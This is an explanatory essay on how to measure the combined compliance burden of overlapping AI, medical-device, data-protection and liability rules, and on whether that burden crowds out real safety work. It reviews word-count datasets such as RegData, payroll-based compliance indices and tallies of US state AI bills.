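# Measuring the combined burden of overlapping AI rules and its effect on safety work

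## What does "cumulative burden" mean for an AI system?

The cumulative burden of regulation is the total money, staff time and attention that a firm or product requires to comply with all the rules that apply to it. Economists developed ways to count rules and estimate their costs long before anyone regulated artificial intelligence. The subject now comes up for AI because one system can fall under data-protection, product-safety, liability and AI-specific law at the same time, and because some critics suspect that the resulting paperwork takes resources away from safety work.

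Take a small company that makes software for reading chest X-rays. A hospital sends the software an image, the software marks any suspected collapsed lung or tumour, and a radiologist decides what to do. The company trained the software on past patients' scans and sells it in the European Union and the United States. These are the main laws the company has to deal with.

| Kind of law | European Union | United States |
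|---|---|---|
| Data protection | The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes the developer find a legal ground for using patients' scans, secure them and assess privacy risks in writing; national data-protection authorities enforce it. | The health-privacy law HIPAA makes a developer that handles scans for a hospital safeguard them and report breaches to the hospital; the Department of Health and Human Services enforces it. |
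| Product safety | The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) makes the developer prove clinical performance, run a quality system and track faults after sale; independent testing bodies certify the product and national authorities police the market. | The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes the developer get the software through federal review before sale and report serious malfunctions afterwards; the Food and Drug Administration enforces it. |
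| Liability | For products sold from 9 December 2026, the revised Product Liability Directive makes the developer compensate people whom defective software injures, even without negligence; injured people enforce it in national courts. | State injury law makes the developer pay for harm from defective design or missing warnings; injured patients enforce it in court. |
| AI-specific | From 2 August 2028 the AI Act makes the developer manage AI risks, check training data for bias, keep logs and allow for human oversight; testing bodies check before sale and national authorities afterwards. | No federal statute is specific to such software; a Texas act in force since January 2026 makes the health-care provider, and not the developer, tell patients about the AI, and the state attorney general enforces it. |

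The AI Act entry needs the most care because the dates changed in 2026. The Act treats a product as high-risk if it falls under one of the product laws in Section A of the Act's first annex and needs an outside check before sale. Software that informs a diagnosis generally meets both conditions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, set the 2028 date for such products and removed only machinery from Section A, so the X-ray software is still covered. A version already on the market by that date is exempt from the duties until the company significantly changes its design. Software intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed, and this may apply to software sold to public hospitals.

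The entry may change again. A pending bill, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would simplify the device rules and alter the same annex. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), the bill would make device law the primary framework for this kind of software.

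### What belongs in the burden

A rule adds to the burden only what the company would not have spent without it. A careful maker would test X-ray software on patients from several hospitals even if no law demanded it, and that testing is not a compliance cost. If C(R) is what the company spends on building, checking and documenting the product under a set of rules R, the burden is

B = C(R) − C(∅),

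where ∅ stands for no rules at all. Nobody observes C(∅). Anyone who estimates the burden has to guess at it, and a company that wants lighter rules has a reason to guess low.

Attention is the hardest part of C to estimate. CCIA Europe's *Moving beyond surface-level simplification of the EU digital rulebook* (2026), a submission to the European Commission from a technology trade association, describes a "triple-clock" after a security breach: 24 hours for an early warning under the EU's cybersecurity directive (NIS2), 72 hours as standard practice, and 96 hours for high-risk breaches under the GDPR. The 96-hour figure comes from a proposed amendment; the GDPR in force gives companies 72 hours. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) listed the GDPR changes as still under negotiation. The complaint still holds with two deadlines, because in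 a small company the people who write the notifications are probably also the people who should be fixing the vulnerability. CCIA Europe does not estimate how many hours the notifications take from them.

The number of laws is a poor measure of the burden, though people often use it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists eight other EU instruments or groups of instruments alongside the AI Act, including the Cyber Resilience Act and the Digital Services Act. That list is too long for the X-ray company, because the Cyber Resilience Act exempts medical devices and the Digital Services Act is about online intermediaries. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) covers more than 40 documents from several continents, but these include voluntary frameworks and American state acts about chatbots and hiring. A count also treats all laws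 as equal, although the MDR alone may cost the company more than everything else in the table.

The burden can also grow while the number of laws stays the same. In a recital to the 2026 amendments, the European Union acknowledged that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected" and attributed this to delays in publishing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement. Without a standard, the company has to work out for itself what would satisfy an inspector. Only one such standard had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

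Stringency, meaning how much a rule changes what a firm must do, is also separate from length. The AI Act's article on AI literacy was originally a single sentence that required companies to ensure, as best they could, a sufficient level of AI knowledge among their staff. The European Union replaced it with a longer but less demanding version. Under its three paragraphs, companies need only take measures to support that knowledge and don't have to guarantee any particular level. A short rule can also be very stringent, since a one-line ban can end a product.

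A large burden does not show that a rule is bad. The burden is a gross figure, while a rule's net effect also includes the injuries it prevents, the trust it creates and the costs to other people. An official evaluation of the EU's device rules, summarised by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), found unnecessary costs for companies and delays in patients' access to devices. The delays matter a great deal, but patients bear them, so they belong in the net effect and not in the company's burden. Kyrychenko and colleagues point out that a single AI decision can break several laws at once, which they call "cumulative penalty exposure". The burden excludes the resulting fines because they come from breaking rules, but it includes any extra money a company spends on complying because it fears them.

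### How rules meet

Overlap means that two or more rules govern the same activity. By 2025, complaints about it were common enough that the European Parliament commissioned a study. The word covers quite different situations, most of which apply to the X-ray software.

Rules duplicate each other when they make a company do the same work twice. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, from the device industry association MedTech Europe, gives the example of AI software that detects cancer in tissue samples. The MDR already requires the maker to demonstrate clinical validity and manage safety over the product's life, and the association argues that a separate procedure for the AI part would repeat this without adding "a single meaningful patient safety check". In a broader example from CCIA Europe, a system that makes automated decisions may need a privacy assessment under the GDPR, a fundamental-rights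 assessment under the AI Act and reports under the EU's platform-work directive, all on much the same risks. The X-ray company avoids most of this because the AI Act requires the fundamental-rights assessment only for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

Two rules conflict when obeying one means breaking the other. Under the AI Act, the company must look for bias, which it can hardly do without data on patients' ethnicity, but the GDPR forbids the use of such data unless an exception applies. EU lawmakers wrote an exception into the AI Act. Its current wording lets the company use the data if it meets six conditions: no other data would do, technical limits prevent reuse, access is controlled, nobody outside receives the data, the company deletes the data afterwards, and it records why it needed the data. This removed the conflict but added paperwork. In other cases, it is harder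 to tell whether the rules conflict. CCIA Europe argues that the EU's Data Act stops companies from passing a user's data to the largest platforms, while the GDPR entitles the user to have the data passed on. The Commission's guidance limits the Data Act's ban to mandatory sharing, but the association replies that guidance cannot override a statute.

Rules reinforce each other when each makes the other work better. The MDR requires the company to collect reports of findings that its software missed. Liability law makes ignoring those reports expensive, because an injured patient's lawyer will ask for them. Someone who simply counted rules would find two covering one activity and might propose removing one, which would make the other less effective.

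A gap is the opposite problem, a risk that no rule covers. Before lawmakers settled the 2026 amendments, some members of the European Parliament wanted to move medical devices to Section B of the annex, where most of the AI Act does not apply directly and product law is supposed to incorporate its requirements. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that go with it. MedTech Europe replied that oversight would stay as strong under device law. The Council, which represents the member states, prevailed, and MedTech Europe reported with regret that parallel duties under both laws remain. The debate now concerns the pending device bill. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing bodies, whose members are paid to do independent checks, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer such checks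 could create new risks for patients.

One side says the AI Act's second layer of rules is duplication, and the other says removing it would open a gap. They disagree about whether device checks already catch the faults peculiar to AI. The European Union says the AI Act covers bias, unpredictable behaviour, weak robustness, attacks and opacity, and complements product law "without duplicating" it. Yet the same regulation requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where AI Act duties may be limited because product law already protects people equally well, which suggests there is some overlap. The amount of overlap probably varies by requirement. The MDR requires clinical evidence for the intended patients but has no article on bias in training data, while the requirements for quality systems seem suitable for merging.

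### Safety work and paper compliance

Safety-relevant behaviour is anything a developer does that changes the chance or size of harm, such as testing, fixing faults, delaying a release or monitoring use. Paper compliance, or box-checking, satisfies a rule's documentation requirements without changing the risk.

Suppose the X-ray company runs a bias test and finds that its software misses, say, 12% of collapsed lungs in women and 6% in men. Its engineers trace the difference to a training set with too few scans of women. They buy more of those scans, retrain the software, repeat the test and release the product four months late. Now suppose a rival gets the same result, records it in its technical file with a note that overall accuracy meets the target, and releases on time.

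Both companies ran a bias test and can produce a report on it. Filing the report would have been the right thing to do if the test had found no difference, and a filed result reduces risk if it leads hospitals to have a second radiologist check women's scans. The rival may well be breaking the AI Act, which requires companies to correct bias as well as detect it. But an inspector who checks only whether the file contains a bias test will pass both companies.

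The two remaining questions are whether anyone can measure the combined load of all these rules and whether a heavier load changes how much real safety work developers do.

Even accurate cost figures cannot show on their own how rules affect safety. Suppose two medical AI companies each report 2,000 hours of compliance work. The first spent 1,500 of those hours retraining and retesting its system, while the second spent 1,500 formatting documents for different authorities. The same burden would affect patients differently in each case. A rising burden could therefore mean that the rules are prompting more safety work, or only that the forms have got longer. The effect also depends on who did the work. If the second company hired a consultant for the forms, its engineers lost little time. If it took engineers off testing, the rules crowded out safety work, meaning that compliance displaced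 work that would have reduced harm. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs records of faults found and fixed, releases delayed and staff moved, and some idea of what the company would have done under lighter rules.

### The two camps

Industry groups mostly argue that the combined burden is too heavy and displaces safety work. CCIA Europe cites the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, for the claim that overlapping digital rules impose disproportionate costs. It adds that duplicate reporting takes engineers away from the teams that protect users. It also links overlap to an International Monetary Fund estimate that barriers inside the EU act like a 110% tariff on services, but that estimate covers trade barriers of every kind, so it doesn't measure the cost of overlapping digital rules. Criticism also comes from outside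 industry. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mainly provided more time.

Rights organisations reject the framing. *Response to the Call for Evidence for the Digital Fitness Check* (2026), from the European civil-liberties network Liberties, argues that fundamental rights are not "red tape" and that the problem with EU digital law is weak enforcement. It cites a finding by the campaign group noyb that only about 1.3% of cases before data-protection authorities end in a fine. This suggests weak enforcement, but some of the other cases may have ended in a correction or had no merit, and the figure is not evidence of what compliance costs. Liberties also notes, as industry groups tend not to, that rewriting the rules is itself costly because companies that prepared for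 the old version have to start again.

The camps' positions on procedure are closer than their language suggests. Liberties concedes that small firms struggle with "duplicative procedures" and inconsistent interpretation, and it favours shared guidance and single points of contact. CCIA Europe wants companies to assess a system once and reuse the result under every law, and says this need not lower protection. Liberties expects that the Commission's current approach to simplification would lower protection and benefit the largest technology companies most.

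## Can the burden be read from the text of the rules?

Text is the easiest part of regulation to measure. It is public, it goes back decades, and researchers can count it without guessing what companies would have spent if there were no rules. But it is hard to know whether the count is closely related to the burden.

Economists used to measure regulation by counting pages, often those of the *Federal Register*, the US government's daily journal. Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin (2014) explained in *RegData* why this works badly. The journal also prints proposals, meeting notices and sometimes hundreds of blank pages, and a repeal adds pages just as a new rule does. They proposed counting the binding words in the rules in force instead. Their dataset, also named RegData, has gone through several versions and is probably the best-known text measure of regulation.

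### How RegData works

The raw material is the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the US federal rules in force. It has 50 subject titles, and below them about 8,100 parts of some 7,500 words each. A part normally covers a single programme or function. RegData works at this level because, as QuantGov's *RegData 4.1 User Guide* explains, the provisions within a part tend to matter to the same industries. (QuantGov is the project that publishes the data.)

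A program counts how often the strings "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited" appear in each part, and the total is the part's restriction count. In November 2019 the whole Code had 1.07 million restrictions in nearly 103 million words, according to the Mercatus Center, the George Mason University research centre that first published RegData.

The next step is to work out whom these restrictions affect. The Code's headings are little help, because a shipowner has to follow rules under "Shipping", "Navigation and Navigable Waters" and "Transportation". The 2014 version of RegData searched the text for terms associated with each industry. Later versions use a classifier, a program that learns from example documents which words go with which industry. The classifier gives each part a relevance score between 0 and 1 for each industry, roughly the probability that the part concerns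 that industry.

The last step is to multiply and add. If r(p) is the number of restrictions in part p, and a(p, i) is the relevance of part p to industry i, the load on industry i is

L(i) = Σ r(p) × a(p, i),

where the sum runs over all parts of the Code. Suppose there are only two regulations and two industries, with invented numbers:

| Regulation | Restrictions | Relevance to device makers | Relevance to hospitals |
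|---|---|---|---|
| Medical-device rule | 200 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Patient-records rule | 100 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| **Load on the industry** | | 200 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.3 = **210** | 200 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.8 = **120** |

The scores in a row need not add up to 1, since one regulation can bind both industries. If the agency adds 50 restrictions to the patient-records rule, the hospitals' load rises by 40 and the device makers' by 15. RegData attracted economists because it gives a separate number for each industry, while a page count gives one number a year for the whole country. Researchers can therefore check whether industries whose load grew faster did worse.

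RegData is harder to apply to AI because it sorts companies by the North American industry classification, whose 2022 edition has no category for AI developers. The maker of X-ray software would probably be grouped with software publishers or device makers, and its measured burden would be an average for firms that mostly do other things.

### From restrictions to economic growth

The most influential result from RegData is an estimate that the build-up of federal restrictions had lowered American economic growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year since 1980. Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto (2020) reached it in *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* by combining RegData with economic figures for 22 industries from 1977 to 2012. They estimated that if the rules had stayed at their 1980 level, the economy would have been nearly 25% larger in 2012, a difference of about $4 trillion, or $13,000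 per person.

These figures come partly from data and partly from Schumpeterian theory, in which economies grow when firms improve their products and new firms enter the market. Rules can change the return on both. The three economists derived their regression equation from this theory, used the industry data to estimate the model's parameters, and then reran the fitted model with restrictions frozen at the 1980 level.

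The data showed how output moved in industries where restrictions grew quickly compared with industries where they grew slowly. The model determined which variables went into the equation, how long an effect lasts, and what the frozen economy, which nobody has observed, would have looked like. The 25 points can't sensibly be divided into a share from data and a share from theory, because the simulation needs both. But the assumption about how long effects last matters a lot. A loss of 0.8 points a year compounds over 32 years into a gap of more than 20%, while the same loss for only five years leaves a gap of about 4%.

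President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers later used the 0.8 figure, from a 2016 working-paper version, as the headline of a report on deregulation. In Econbrowser's *A Curiously Non-Quantitative Assessment of Deregulation Effects on Economic Growth*, the economist Menzie Chinn objected that the figure was too fragile for that use. Actual output fell significantly below the simulated path only in 2008, 28 years into the simulation and in the middle of a severe recession. Chinn suspected that the model could not reproduce recessions. He also noticed that several industries invested less in the simulation than they did in reality. Chinn worried about nonlinear estimation as well, which may apply less to the published version because it describes its specification as linear, but his point about 2008 does not depend on whether the specification is linear.

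The estimate also depends on the measure. *Quantifying Deregulation and its Economic Effects* (Cascaldi-Garcia and Iacoviello, 2026) cites an earlier growth model by Dawson and Seater that used page counts and put the loss at about 2 percentage points a year for 1949–2005. The two results also differ in period and model, so they don't contradict each other, but a reader could take either number as the cost of regulation.

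It is also hard to tell whether rules cause poor performance, since lawmakers often regulate an industry because it is in trouble, as they did with banks after 2008. McLaughlin and John Wong tried to address this by using the age of American states, since older states have had longer to accumulate rules. According to the Cicero Institute's *McLaughlin’s “The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth”*, they found that 10% more restrictions reduced growth by 0.37 percentage points. Their method assumes that a state's age affects growth only through regulation, which is a strong assumption because older states also tend to have older industries and infrastructure.

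### What the newer measures correct

RegData 6.0, which covers 1970 to 2025, can be used to measure density, the expected number of restrictions per 1,000 words of the rules relevant to an industry. This corrects for length, since a long rulebook contains more binding words than a short one even if most of it is definitions and explanation. The 2019 figures for the whole Code give about 10 restrictions per 1,000 words. Between 1998 and 2024, an increase of one restriction per 1,000 words was associated with about 0.7% lower real output in an industry and 1.2% lower real value added.

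Density is a poor measure of cumulative burden, though. If an agency doubles the number of rules and writes the new ones in the same style, a company has twice as much to comply with, but the density stays the same. If the agency adds ten pages of helpful examples, the density falls although every duty remains. Density may be closer to stringency than a raw count is, but it leaves out accumulation, which the raw count was meant to measure.

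Cascaldi-Garcia and Iacoviello, economists at the Federal Reserve, addressed two other faults, direction and weight. A keyword count doesn't distinguish a headline about looser airline regulation from one about tighter airline regulation. A count of published rules gives an exemption for a single ship the same weight as the repeal of a major environmental regulation. They measured news coverage instead, collecting about 611,000 *New York Times* articles from 1960 to 2025 that contained terms related to regulation and the economy. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to score how central deregulation was to each article, based on its first 3,000 characters. The score took into account whether the article reported a call for change, a proposal or an enacted measure. Important reforms get more weight because they get more coverage.

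They checked the scores against human coders on a random sample and found a correlation of 0.69, which they call strong agreement. The two sets of scores therefore share about half their variation, which is probably good enough for tracking a national trend but not for judging a single article. They also built a second index from *Federal Register* documents, and the news index ran nearly a year ahead of it. That lead is useful for studying investors, who react to announcements. In their estimates, unexpected deregulation raised investment, productivity and GDP.

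The index is less useful for measuring the combined burden on an AI company. It tracks changes in the political climate, which the two economists distinguish from the continuing burden of compliance. A proposal that gets front-page coverage and then fails can raise the index without changing any compliance requirement. The economists also acknowledge that newspapers may cover controversial issues more than economically important ones.

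### What a word count misses

Suppose one rule provides that companies may not sell X-ray software, and another allows them to sell it if they meet 20 conditions, each with its own "must". RegData would count one restriction in the first rule and 20 in the second, although the first ends the business. Similarly, the AI Act's exception for bias testing adds binding text through its six conditions, but it gives companies a permission they would otherwise lack.

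The Mercatus Center's *Healthcare RegData* supplements the count with measures of complexity, including sentence length, readability and the number of conditional statements. These can identify a rule with many exceptions, but they don't show whether a condition loosens or tightens the rule.

Deregulation can add text for the same reason. A rule from the US Treasury's financial-crimes office exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners but set new deadlines for foreign companies. McLaughlin (2026), in *Can Trump’s Regulatory Reforms Be Measured?*, classifies the rule as mixed, because whether it reduces burden depends on whose burden one measures. Text can also shrink without changing anyone's work much, as when the US oceans agency deleted a part of the Code that consisted only of a cross-reference.

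The number of rules can rise while a measure of their restrictiveness falls, as happened in Canada. Statistics Canada's *Regulatory Accumulation, Business Dynamism and Economic Growth in Canada* (2025) uses a count of federal requirements that the consultancy KPMG built with the transport ministry. The count rose by 37% between 2006 and 2021, and faster than average in electricity, transport and electronic communications. Over much of that period, an OECD index of how far regulation restricts competition in similar sectors fell by 13%. Airlines, for instance, got more safety and customer-service rules while new carriers could enter the market more easily. Both measures can be right, since the OECD index covers only barriers to competition.

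In The Regulatory Review's *Cutting Through the Rhetoric of Cutting Red Tape* (2018), the law professor Jodi Short listed nine objections to measuring regulation by counting words such as "must". She objects that a duty to put the right telephone number on a form counts the same as a duty to maintain safety protocols in a mine. The count also includes the "must" in questions such as "Must I do X?", even when the regulation's answer is no. Many of the requirements bind the government itself, or apply only to companies that choose to seek a grant or a lease. Short concludes in *The Trouble with Counting* that such studies are "irrational and empirically unsound".

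These faults are not equally large. The KPMG count separates requirements on industry from those on government departments, which made up only 4.8% of the total in 2019. The share may be higher in the United States, but in Canada at least, rules that bind the government do not seriously distort the count. Differences in weight between requirements are a much bigger problem, and no version of the count removes them.

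The Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank that might be expected to favor RegData, pointed out that the federal data also omit state regulation and the guidance agencies issue outside the Code. For the X-ray company, the federal count would include the rules on health privacy and medical devices but omit the Texas disclosure act, state injury law (much of which judges made case by case), and the security terms that a hospital writes into its contracts. An American company could therefore face a heavy liability burden that barely appears in the count.

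The text of the rules also doesn't show how agencies enforce them. McLaughlin notes that agencies can change inspections, penalties and permits without changing a word of the rules. Nor does the text show the rules' benefits, some of which go to the regulated companies. Short cites evidence that companies raise capital more cheaply in countries that enforce securities law well.

### The defence of counting

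McLaughlin (2026), in *Capturing the Administrative State, Word by Word*, concedes that no metric is perfect and that not every "must" is equally burdensome. He defends counting restrictions because anyone can observe them, repeat the count and compare it over time, and because the count comes closer than page totals to what people mean by burden. He also notes that the Congressional Budget Office, which provides Congress with neutral analysis, relied partly on RegData in one of its assessments, and that several states have used similar counts to set targets for cutting rules. This is evidence that the data are useful, though it doesn't show that they measure burden accurately.

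A statistical argument also supports the count. If a quarter of the "musts" in every industry impose no burden, and this share stays constant, comparisons between industries and years still work. Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin also checked that their measure moved as expected in known episodes of regulation and deregulation. But the Canadian figures give some reason for doubt. RegData's Canadian version and KPMG's count have nearly the same purpose, yet RegData finds only about 30% as many restrictions as KPMG finds requirements. A constant difference in level would be harmless, but federal rules grow by 1.1% a year in RegData and 2.1% in KPMG's count.

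Targets for reducing the count create another problem, because officials can meet them by redrafting. For example, they can merge three sentences that each contain "must" into one sentence with a single "must" and a list of three duties. Virginia set out to cut its requirements by 25% and, by McLaughlin's account, achieved about 33%. How much work this saved companies depends on which requirements it cut, not just on how many.

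In The Regulatory Review's *Improving How We Measure Cumulative Regulatory Impact*, Stuart Shapiro, a scholar of regulatory policy, observes that most people who try to measure the total effect of regulation either consider regulation too burdensome or work for institutions that do. McLaughlin fits this description, as he is at the Hoover Institution and is a visiting fellow at the Pacific Legal Foundation, both of which favour lighter regulation. Shapiro thinks some of the resulting criticism is fair, but he still wants more measurement, by more kinds of researchers, because poor estimates otherwise go unanswered.

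Affiliation probably has little influence on the count itself, since a program does the counting and others can repeat it. It is more likely to affect which questions researchers ask, and a dataset of restrictions lends itself to studies of cost. But the results do not always suit deregulators. Shapiro and two colleagues used counts to show that the first Trump administration had cut very little regulation despite its claims. McLaughlin's figures for the second administration are similar. The White House reported 646 deregulatory actions in the first eight months of the 2025 fiscal year, but only 218 of them affected the Code, and McLaughlin's comparison of the text found that restrictions fell by just 0.87%.

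McLaughlin now argues that one measure is not enough. He wants researchers to read each rule and classify it as deregulatory, regulatory, mixed, a delay or housekeeping before adding counts, costs and enforcement data. In a first attempt with Dariel Rozinsky, he identified 481 deregulatory rules among 2,334 final rules. Of those 481, 128 only delayed something, and just 13 came with dollar figures. With this approach, McLaughlin largely accepts the critics' point about whether rules add or remove burden. The approach does less to measure how large the burden is, which is why other economists start from what employers pay for compliance work.

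### Counting AI bills

People debating American AI law make a cruder version of the same mistake, because they usually count bills, most of which never become law. In March 2026 the White House proposed a federal standard that would override state AI rules. David Sacks, its AI adviser, warned of 50 states going in 50 directions and cited 1,200 AI-related bills introduced that year.

Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, checked that picture against the laws states had passed. Other organisations keep their own tallies, including the Future of Privacy Forum in *The State of State AI* (2025), the privacy professionals' association IAPP in *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), and New York University's technology-policy centre, whose director reported its figures in Brennen (2026), *Where State AI Legislation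 Stands Half Way Into 2026*. The tallies for 2025 alone range from 26 to 1,136.

| What the number covers, 2025 | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related state bills introduced | 1,136 | MultiState, cited by Hayden |
| State and territorial bills about private-sector AI | 589 | National Conference of State Legislatures, cited by IAPP |
| Bills in a narrower tracker | 210 | Future of Privacy Forum |
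| AI laws enacted | 136 or 159 | Hayden; Brennen |
| Enacted laws that directly regulate AI companies | 26 | Hayden |

About one bill in 44 became a law that directly regulates AI companies. Over the longer period from 2023 to 2025, Hayden found 276 AI-related laws, of which 33, in 12 states, had rules specifically for companies or others that develop or use AI. The rest included budget items for university courses, bans on sexual deepfakes and a law on who owns AI-generated content. Many bills are about the government's own conduct. *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026), from the University of Florida's Public Utility Center, found that public-sector governance was the most common theme, with 223 bills, compared with 113 on consumer protection.

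Hayden's memo defends state regulation, so a low count helps its case, just as a high count helps Sacks's. Twenty-six laws could still be a heavy burden. New York's act on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, requires them to publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours and hold back models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act probably requires more of such a company than a dozen laws about disclosing that a chatbot is not human.

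A count of laws does not show whether each one adds to the burden or reduces it, as Colorado illustrates. CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), based on a tracker of state AI legislation, counts 108 AI-related bills there since 2021, of which 38 were mainly about AI and 13 became law. One of the laws it discusses created a task force on AI-generated evidence. *State Spotlight* describes another, from August 2025, as requiring disclosure and impact assessments, but Hayden's account shows that the version that passed only postponed the state's main AI act. Legislators substantially narrowed that act in 2026, according to Brennen. The act, the delay and the narrowing would each add one to a tally of laws.

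Counting similar laws separately also inflates the total. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, and CNTR, a research centre at Brown University, compared 1,804 state and federal bills computationally and found that many borrow language from one another (ACLU and CNTR, 2026). In the first half of 2026, states enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots that mostly build on earlier ones from California and New York. A company may be able to satisfy several with the same warning and the same procedure for users who mention self-harm, but it can't treat them as one law because the states differ on age checks and parental supervision.

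Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, tried to correct the count by classifying bills by what they do. They searched about 1.45 million state bills with a two-tier set of keywords, checked the method against an existing database, and found 3,124 bills that were very likely about AI. They then used a language model, with human validation, to sort these into regulatory, promotional and procedural bills. Regulatory bills made up 61.7%, or roughly 1,900. One in four was purely procedural, setting up a task force, study or report but no substantive policy, leaving about 13% that promote AI.

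This classification improves on a headline count. Most AI bills do aim to regulate, so it would be wrong to dismiss them as studies and subsidies. But the regulatory label covers bills as well as laws, and a regulatory bill may not bind AI companies; a limit on police use of facial recognition, for example, regulates the police. To learn what a law requires of a developer, researchers have to go through it provision by provision, as some teams building datasets of AI law now do.

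## Can it be measured by what firms spend?

Companies pay people to interpret rules, keep records and deal with inspectors. Those wages appear in employment statistics, so economists can estimate part of the burden without reading the rules. *Measuring Regulation* (Simkovic and Zhang, 2019) did this for more than 270 American industries from 1990 to 2017. They assumed a company spends on compliance until another dollar would save less than a dollar in penalties and lawsuits. Stricter rules, heavier fines and more inspections should raise that spending, whether the rules come from Congress, a city council or a judge.

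### The Regulation Index

Simkovic and Zhang started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's dictionary of occupations. It lists about 22 tasks for each occupation and rates their importance. They searched 19,612 task descriptions for words such as "comply", "regulation", "legal" and "safety", and removed false matches (computer "codes", for example) by hand, which left 833 tasks. For each occupation, they calculated what share of the work these tasks make up, weighted by importance. They kept only shares above 20%, for occupations such as lawyers, compliance officers and financial examiners, and set the rest to zero.

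The last step brings in wages. If s(j) is the regulation-related share of occupation j, and n(i, j) and w(i, j) are the number of workers and the hourly wage in that occupation in industry i, the index is

R(i) = 100 × Σ s(j) n(i, j) w(i, j) / Σ n(i, j) w(i, j),

where both sums run over all occupations. The result is the percentage of the industry's wage bill that pays for regulation-related tasks.

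Their example has two workers. The first earns $20 an hour and does nothing related to regulation. The second earns $40 an hour and has two tasks, and the one related to regulation is a third as important as the other. That task is therefore a quarter of the job and costs $10 an hour. The industry pays $60 an hour in total, so the share is 10/60, or about 0.17 (17%). Real industries are far below this. The average industry's index between 2002 and 2016 was also 0.17, but that figure is a percentage, so it means 0.17% of wages.

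Simkovic and Zhang then checked whether the index moved in the right direction after well-known changes in the law.

| Change in the law | Regulated companies | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Policy Act of 2005, which loosened rules on oil and gas extraction | Compliance wages fell by $56 million from 2005 to 2008 | Rose by $40 million in industries that buy oil and gas |
| Tighter drilling rules after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill | Rose by $212 million from 2010 to 2014 | Fell by $11.5 million in the same industries |
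| Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened financial regulation | Rose by 0.19% of the wage bill from 2011 to 2016, or $2.2 billion a year | Rose by 0.03% of the wage bill in real estate |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened financial reporting for listed companies | Rose by 0.022% of the wage bill relative to private companies, an increase of about 8% | Private companies of similar size in the same industry |

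The Sarbanes-Oxley test is the most convincing because it compares similar workplaces in the same industry and year. The effect was nearly three times as large in the states where listed companies had their headquarters, which is where one would expect reporting work to be done. It was indistinguishable from zero at small listed companies, which had exemptions and delays.

The oil and gas tests are weaker because they follow a single industry. Some of the increase after the spill may also reflect spending on lawyers to fight lawsuits, which isn't compliance. Still, the Regulation Index fell after the 2005 deregulation, while the word count in RegData rose. After Dodd-Frank, RegData's measure rose sharply for insurers, although the act changed little for them in practice. The Regulation Index rose much less for insurers than for lenders.

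The index misses some kinds of regulation. A ban on X-ray software would close the company, leaving no compliance staff to count. A rule that requires new equipment costs money but may hardly change the wage bill. Licensing rules mostly affect companies that never enter the market, which have no payroll to examine. The index also uses "safety" as a keyword, so it can count a safety engineer's work as regulatory cost even if the company would have employed the engineer anyway. This is a problem when measuring whether rules displace safety work.

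### The burden by size of firm

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, extended the method to individual firms, using confidential survey data on about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. They dropped the 20% cut-off and gave each task a score between 0 and 1, so a task with several purposes counts only in part. Under their cautious definition, a compliance officer spends 34% of working time on regulation.

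The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance by this cautious definition and 3.33% by a broad one that includes tax. The national total for 2014 varies even more by definition. It was $79 billion on the cautious definition, $239 billion on the broad one with law firms and similar businesses included, and $289 billion with equipment added. The trend is probably more reliable than the level. On the cautious definition, compliance costs grew by about 1% a year after inflation, roughly half as fast as the economy.

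Mid-sized firms spent the largest share of their wages on compliance. For firms with around 500 employees, that share was about 47% higher than for the smallest firms and 18% higher than for the largest. Trebbi and colleagues found two likely reasons. Many rules exempt small firms, so requirements increase as a firm grows, while very large firms can spread the work of specialists over more employees. They found no sign that differences in enforcement explained the pattern.

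This doesn't show that regulation places a light burden on start-ups. The data cover only existing firms, and the method doesn't separate out the one-off cost of learning the rules or include fees to outside lawyers and consultants. In surveys, those fees made up only 3% of compliance costs in finance and 9% in manufacturing, but a ten-person AI company probably relies much more on outside advice.

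The index also differs from RegData on the American states. RegData ranks California as the most heavily regulated, but large states tend to have more rules of every kind. In a research note on ProMarket, compliance took up 1.62% of the wage bill in California and 1.53% in Florida in 2014, adjusted for industry mix. According to the note, these are gross costs, which cannot show whether California regulates too much or Florida too little.

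Payroll data have an advantage when a company is under several laws, because they count each hour of a compliance officer's time once, no matter how many laws it serves. But they do not show which law made the hour necessary, so they cannot isolate the effect of the AI Act. They may also miss much of the work in an AI company. If machine-learning engineers spend a day a week on technical documentation, the index will pick this up only if O\*NET lists regulatory tasks for their occupation.

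### Hours of paperwork

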